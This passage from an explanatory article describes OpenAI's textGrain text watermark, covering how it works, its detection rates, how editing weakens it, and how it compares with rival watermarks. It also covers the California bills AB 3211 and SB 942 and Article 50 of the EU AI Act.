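4. The model draws a group at random with these new probabilities, then a word from within it, keeping the words' original proportions.

"Cold" made up 0.25 of its group's 0.35, so its new probability is 0.25/0.35 × 0.69, or about 0.49.

| Word | Original probability | Probability under this key |
|---|---|---|
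| warm | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| calm | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| cold | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| sunny | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| mild | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| bright | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The key reduces the entropy here by about a fifth, from 2.43 to 1.96 bits. "Cold" is now the most likely word, but the model can still write any of the six, and will write "cold" only about half the time if someone repeats the prompt. Under Aaronson's scheme, it would write the same word every time. The detector later rebuilds the groups and costs, checks how strongly the key favoured each token's group, and adds up the scores much as Aaronson's detector does.

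### How well textGrain works

OpenAI's published figures assume a target false positive rate of 1%. On psychology text, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words), according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. At a 1% rate, a university that checked 10,000 honestly written essays would wrongly flag about 100 of them, which is a lot if each leads to a disciplinary case.

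Editing reduces detection much more than passage length does. In a test on 400-token texts, detection fell from 92% to 66% when OpenAI replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when it replaced 25%. Replacing a word spoils its own score and those of the next few tokens, because the key's numbers for those tokens depended on it. If the key looked back three tokens, replacing 10% of the tokens at random would spoil about a third of the scores, and replacing 25% would spoil about two-thirds. In 2024 OpenAI had described its earlier method as effective even against paraphrasing, but gave no figures. The textGrain results make that claim look optimistic, unless the earlier method was much more robust.

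Aaronson's watermark may have been sturdier than textGrain. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) proves that textGrain is harder to find after heavy editing. The proof assumes that as a text's length of *n* tokens grows, the share of tokens that keep the watermark shrinks as *n*^(−*a*), and the total probability of all tokens except the model's top choice shrinks as *n*^(−*b*). A detector can find Aaronson's watermark if 2*a* + *b* is below 1, but textGrain only if *a* + *b* is below ½. If *a* and *b* are both 0.3, for example, Aaronson's watermark is still detectable, but no detector can find textGrain.

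Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the problem to the fixed number of columns in textGrain's table rather than to the entropy budget, because they constructed another scheme with the same entropy loss that remained detectable. OpenAI could therefore reduce the problem by adding columns, but it would then need a better detector than a simple sum. The proof applies to very long texts and doesn't give a detection rate for a school essay. Neither researcher works at OpenAI, but both work at the same university as Li and Su.

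textGrain did at least as well as the other watermarks OpenAI tested, including Google's SynthID-Text, but OpenAI gave no figures for the comparison, as Rijo noted. Competitors have since published theirs. Sander and colleagues tested several watermarks on 200-token answers from an open model, at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1% and with the variety of the answers held equal. textGrain and SynthID-Text each detected 89%, and Meta's own TextSeal2 detected 91%, a difference within the margin of error. textGrain's 89% is higher than OpenAI's own figure of 80% despite the stricter threshold, which shows how much these results depend on the model and the subject matter.

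The gap widened with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft tokens for it to check. textGrain then caught 67%, or 84% with OpenAI's method for this case, which made generation about 5% less efficient. TextSeal2 caught 89% without that loss. On 2 December 2026 the French company Mistral published *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which describes a watermark that switches between hidden sets of keys to keep answers varied. The watermark caught 91–95% of 256-token answers at the same 0.1% rate, ahead of textGrain, SynthID-Text and TextSeal2. Both companies were testing their own products, so the exact ranking deserves some caution, but textGrain doesn't appear to have a clear lead.

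OpenAI found no meaningful drop in its Astra model's benchmark results when the watermark was on, according to *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an interview with Li for the newspaper China Science Daily.

### Who gets the watermark, and who can check for it

ChatGPT and Codex will add the watermark by default for eligible users on all plans in the EU. Businesses that use OpenAI's API can turn it on for selected models anywhere in the world, but nothing else changes outside the EU. OpenAI says the regional approach gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". Because ChatGPT's text normally has no watermark in London or New York, failing to find one in an essay written there is almost no evidence that ChatGPT didn't write it.

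Anthropic, by contrast, announced on 14 August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text, which relies on a key to run a kind of tournament among tokens drawn from the model's usual probabilities. Anthropic is applying the watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. It also plans to add the watermark to older models.

John Gruber, who writes about Apple, criticised the announcement because he doubted that anyone could hide a signal in the choice of words without affecting the prose. Aaronson replied that the model was always picking at random from a vast number of about equally good texts. The evidence favours Aaronson. When Google served watermarked answers to some Gemini users, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly from those for unwatermarked answers. Gruber's worry applies to an older family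 of watermarks that do raise the probability of certain words.

The companies also differ on who should be able to check a text. Anthropic has promised a detection API, which Aaronson understands will be open to anyone. OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organisations apply to use its detector, and decides case by case. It cites "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Li gave 樊 another reason: with unlimited access, a cheat could submit a text, change some words and try again until the watermark disappeared.

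Google tightly limited who could detect the SynthID watermark in Gemini's text. According to Aaronson, this left the watermark of little use to his academic colleagues, who have been begging him for a way to tell whether students are cheating.

Li's argument is sound, but OpenAI accepts the same risk with its public checker for images and audio. OpenAI's concern about errors is more specific to text, where a positive result is often an accusation against a named student or employee. Limiting how often each person can use the detector would slow the trial-and-error attack. Sander and colleagues offer another compromise. TextSeal2 can combine two keys, so a company could publish one key that lets anyone run a weaker test and keep the other for full checks.

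A correct positive result from OpenAI's detector indicates that a text contains OpenAI's watermark, but not how much of the text a person wrote, which account produced it, who owns it or is legally responsible for it, or whether it is true. Li thinks textGrain will mainly catch people who copy and paste text without changing it, and recommends treating a positive result as a lead to follow up.

OpenAI promised the EU rollout within weeks of 5 October and said it would open-source the technology, but gave no date for that. A month later Timewell (2026), a Japanese company that writes about AI, still described the watermark as "rolling out". As of early December there was no public sign that OpenAI had finished the rollout or released the code.

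## OpenAI's support for California's AB 3211, and the laws that followed

In August 2024, OpenAI explained why it was holding back its text watermark and backed AB 3211, a California bill that would have required companies to mark AI content. Democratic Assemblymember Buffy Wicks had introduced the bill that February. By the time OpenAI's support became public, legislators had removed the bill's mentions of text.

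### What AB 3211 would have required

The bill followed a plan laid out in April in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024): mark both artificial content and real recordings, and make large platforms show the marks to their users. The bill therefore targeted more than just AI companies.

The last version, the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), required developers whose systems could make realistic depictions of people, places or events to attach provenance data that was hard to remove, using a watermark, metadata or a digital fingerprint. It gave first priority to recording that the content was synthetic, then to the developer's name, and last, only where the technique allowed, to the time and the synthetic portions. This ranking would have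 mattered for watermarks, which hold much less information than metadata.

Developers also had to give the public a tool, either their own or another company's, for reading the data. Before releasing a new marking method, they had to test whether people could strip the marks or add them to genuine content. They then had 90 days to send the full results to the state's Department of Technology.

Makers of cameras and other recording devices had to let users attach provenance data to what they recorded, with location and other personal information left out by default. Platforms with at least two million monthly users in California had to label synthetic content that carried provenance data. If a platform found no such data in a post, it had to label the post's provenance as unknown.

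The June version, the California Legislature's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), was much stricter:

| | 10 June 2024 | 23 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| Type of mark | "Maximally indelible" watermark | Any provenance data that is hard to remove |
| Chatbots | Must get users' consent before a conversation | No such duty |
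| Database | Developers store fingerprints of potentially deceptive content | No such duty |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million or 5% of global annual revenue, whichever is greater | $100,000 per violation if intentional or grossly negligent, otherwise $25,000 |
| Start for developers | 1 February 2025 | 1 July 2026 |

Wicks had already agreed in June to the later start and to penalties of at most $500,000, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024). It called the original penalties "extremely excessive". A rewrite on 22 August made the other big changes, and legislators cut the penalties again a day later.

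The June bill's definition of synthetic content named text, but the August version defined it as information "including images, videos, and audio". The removal looks deliberate, although it could be argued from the word "including" that text was still covered. Legislators also replaced academic dishonesty with defamation in the bill's list of harms. A company could reasonably have concluded that it did not have to watermark a chatbot's essays.

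### OpenAI's letter

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the company's support in a letter to Wicks, which Reuters reviewed. According to Tong's *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content*, Kwon wrote that provenance requirements such as watermarking were important, especially in an election year, and that new standards could help people "avoid confusion between human-generated and photorealistic AI-generated content".

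Reuters didn't date the letter, but the word "photorealistic" suggests that OpenAI was probably supporting the August rewrite of the bill. That version called for clear labels on "photorealistic synthetic content", while the June version referred to generative AI content in general. If OpenAI was supporting the August version, its letter was consistent with its refusal to watermark ChatGPT's text, because the call for labels on photorealistic content wouldn't apply to text.

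Adobe and Microsoft sent similar letters, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California's AI Watermarking Bill* (Jackson, 2024). Their trade group, BSA, had opposed the bill in April, before legislators amended it, calling it unworkable and overly burdensome. OpenAI was not on BSA's member list that month, so BSA's opposition doesn't show that OpenAI changed its mind. OpenAI had joined by 11 June, when BSA (2024) wrote to legislators about a different AI bill.

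### The objections and the replies

The most persistent opponents were a coalition of business groups led by TechNet, which represents technology companies. In June, TechNet (2024) argued that the bill required things nobody could yet do reliably. It cited researchers at the University of Maryland who had broken every available watermarking method and inserted fake marks into images. It also argued that honest companies would comply but people who wanted to deceive would strip the marks.

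Wicks replied that no system was perfect, but that watermarks combined with testing and disclosure would make deception "far more difficult". The bill's supporters, including the union SEIU California, also expected it to reduce the harm from fakes but not end it. This argument answers the complaint that watermarks can be removed well, since many people share AI images without trying to hide where they came from, but it is weaker against the complaint that watermarks can be forged, because a false mark can discredit a real photograph. The testing requirement addressed that risk, but only for developers' own systems.

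TechNet's claim to legislators that platforms "cannot watermark text content" was weaker, because Google had announced a text watermark in May, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted, and OpenAI had one ready but unreleased. TechNet's claim that content from another company's model was impossible to detect accurately was stronger. Two years later, OpenAI's and Google's public checkers still recognised only their own companies' content.

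The rewrite didn't win the coalition over. On 26 August TechNet dropped its complaint about text but objected that platforms could not scan and label every post, particularly video and audio. Only a few recording devices could attach provenance data at the time, so the label "unknown provenance" would have appeared on many ordinary photos. TechNet warned that users would start to ignore labels that appeared everywhere. It proposed that each manufacturer offer at least one product that could attach provenance data. It also asked for the test reports to be kept confidential, since they could show attackers how to defeat a company's marks. That request was reasonable, because the bill protected trade secrets but had no exemption from public records requests, and legislators could have granted it without weakening the duty to test.

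The policy writer Dean Ball was more concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In Understanding AI's *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*, he warned that the bill could seriously hamper their development and might affect the industry even more than SB 1047, a safety bill before the same legislature. Software that adds a watermark to finished images is separate from the model, so anyone running the model can delete that software. The original bill banned distributing open-source systems if users could remove the watermarking, which would have covered almost all such systems.

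The August version required less of the websites that host such models. The models they offered had to allow marking "to the greatest extent possible". This change addressed much of Ball's criticism, but the bill still set no minimum size for developers. An individual who substantially modified an image model and released it to Californians would have had the same testing duties as OpenAI.

TechNet objected on privacy grounds to a plan for platforms to let people sign their own work as human-made. It said platforms could not verify those people without collecting more personal information, such as government IDs. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, wanted the bill to focus on the most troublesome content instead of covering everything. The August version dropped the signing plan and let camera users turn provenance data off or choose what it included.

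### The contrast with SB 1047

But OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers and adopt safety plans, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. Kwon wrote to Wiener in August too, arguing that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He wanted the federal government to regulate the most capable models because of their importance for national security.

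Anthropic, by contrast, said the benefits of the amended SB 1047 "likely outweigh the costs" and that it could feasibly comply, Fortune (2024) reported. The Legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

One explanation for the two letters is that OpenAI prefers rules it can already meet. It was attaching signed metadata to its images before it backed AB 3211, and the bill would have let it rely on another company's tool to read that metadata. The bill didn't cover text, and its most difficult new duties fell on platforms and camera makers. OpenAI would still have had some work to do, because a screenshot removes metadata and the bill called for marks that were hard to remove. But it would have had almost two years to add a watermark.

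The other explanation is that OpenAI judged each bill on its merits. AB 3211 dealt with labels and had capped fines, whereas SB 1047 would have created legal liability for dangers much harder to measure. OpenAI had also joined the C2PA steering committee in May, and C2PA metadata is of little use to the public unless platforms display it, which a law can require but an AI developer cannot.

OpenAI's call for federal regulation fits this second explanation less well. TechNet made the same argument against AB 3211, because the US Commerce Department was already working on national standards for marking AI content. National security is a reason to treat SB 1047 differently, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI was willing to accept a state law on labels while federal standards were being developed.

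Both explanations could be true, and it isn't clear from the letters which mattered more. Support for a requirement OpenAI had been resisting would have been better evidence that it judged bills on their merits. Text watermarking was the obvious example, but there is no public sign that OpenAI supported AB 3211 while the bill required it.

### What became law in California

The Assembly passed AB 3211 by 62 votes to 0 on 22 May 2024, with 18 members not voting, according to LegiScan's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024). That version still covered text and allowed fines of 5% of a company's revenue, although the vote is often quoted as a measure of support for the bill. The Senate never voted on the final version. Senator Lena Gonzalez had the bill moved to the inactive file on 31 August, the last day of the session, according to CalMatters' *California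 Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024). The official history lists no reason.

A narrower bill by Senator Josh Becker, SB 942, did pass, and Newsom signed it on 19 September 2024. The *California AI Transparency Act* applies to developers of generative AI systems with more than one million monthly users. They must put hidden, machine-readable provenance data in the images, video and audio their systems generate, let users add a visible label, and offer a free public tool that detects content from those systems.

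In mid-August, SB 942 still required a detection tool that covered text, LexBlog reported, but the law as enacted leaves text out. Within about a month, California legislators had dropped text from both bills that could have forced OpenAI to do something about ChatGPT's writing.

In 2025, Wicks got much of AB 3211 into law through AB 853. It extended SB 942 to large platforms from 2027 and to makers of recording devices from 2028, and delayed the start for AI developers from 1 January to 2 August 2026. OpenAI added audio to its public checker on 31 July 2026, two days before that deadline. The law also covers video, which the checker did not support that summer.

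Legislators continued to revise the rules in 2026. Becker's SB 1000 proposed to drop the visible label option and the one-million-user threshold, according to the California Senate's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). Without the threshold, small developers would face the duties that AB 3211 would have given them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also proposed to stop platforms from removing provenance data from files that users download, something a duty to label content doesn't prevent.

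### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act covers text as well as audio, images and video. It requires providers of AI systems that generate any of these to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. It exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied. The exemption could therefore cover a tool that corrects a student's spelling, but would not cover one that writes the essay.

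The marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. This wording limits how good the mark has to be, but it doesn't excuse companies from marking text just because people can remove the mark. OpenAI's main technical objection in 2024 was that people could do so by translating the text or rewording it with another model. The Act's introductory text, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted when it considered AB 3211, lists watermarks, metadata, fingerprints and logging as possible methods, so companies have some choice.

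Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as SB 942. EU legislators gave providers until 2 December to bring systems already on the market into compliance.

| | AB 3211, August 2024 version (never enacted) | SB 942, as enacted | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio, text |
| Who must act | AI developers, model-hosting sites, recording-device makers, large platforms | AI developers with over one million monthly users | Providers of generative AI systems |
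| Detector duty | Public tool, own or third-party | Free public tool for the developer's own content | Output must be detectable, but the article does not specify a public tool |
| Maximum penalty | $100,000 per violation | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

For a company of OpenAI's size, the EU's penalties can be much larger than California's. Under SB 942, a company whose only violation was failing to provide a detection tool for a full year would be fined about $1.8 million. In the EU, a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

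In June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how companies can meet these duties. OpenAI announced its support on 11 June in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026). It had helped develop the code, along with hundreds of other contributors, and pointed out that in 2025 it had been the first US company to sign the EU's separate code for general-purpose AI. It promised to comply with the requirements that applied to its products, but did not say that it had signed the new code.

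OpenAI also asked for the code to be "flexible enough to reflect the limitations of current techniques". That is a fair request for text, where even a good watermark fails on short or heavily edited passages. But regulators could be too flexible and accept a mark that hardly anyone can detect. OpenAI described provenance as "a nascent field" and listed the measures it had taken for images, without mentioning a text watermark. It announced one, textGrain, less than four months later.

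OpenAI's support for the code is only weak evidence that the company will back burdensome rules. The AI Act had been law for almost two years, and OpenAI would have had to mark text in the EU whether or not it endorsed the code. textGrain's rollout is a better test of its commitment. ChatGPT was on the market long before August 2026, so the December deadline probably applied to it, but by then OpenAI had not announced that the rollout was complete.
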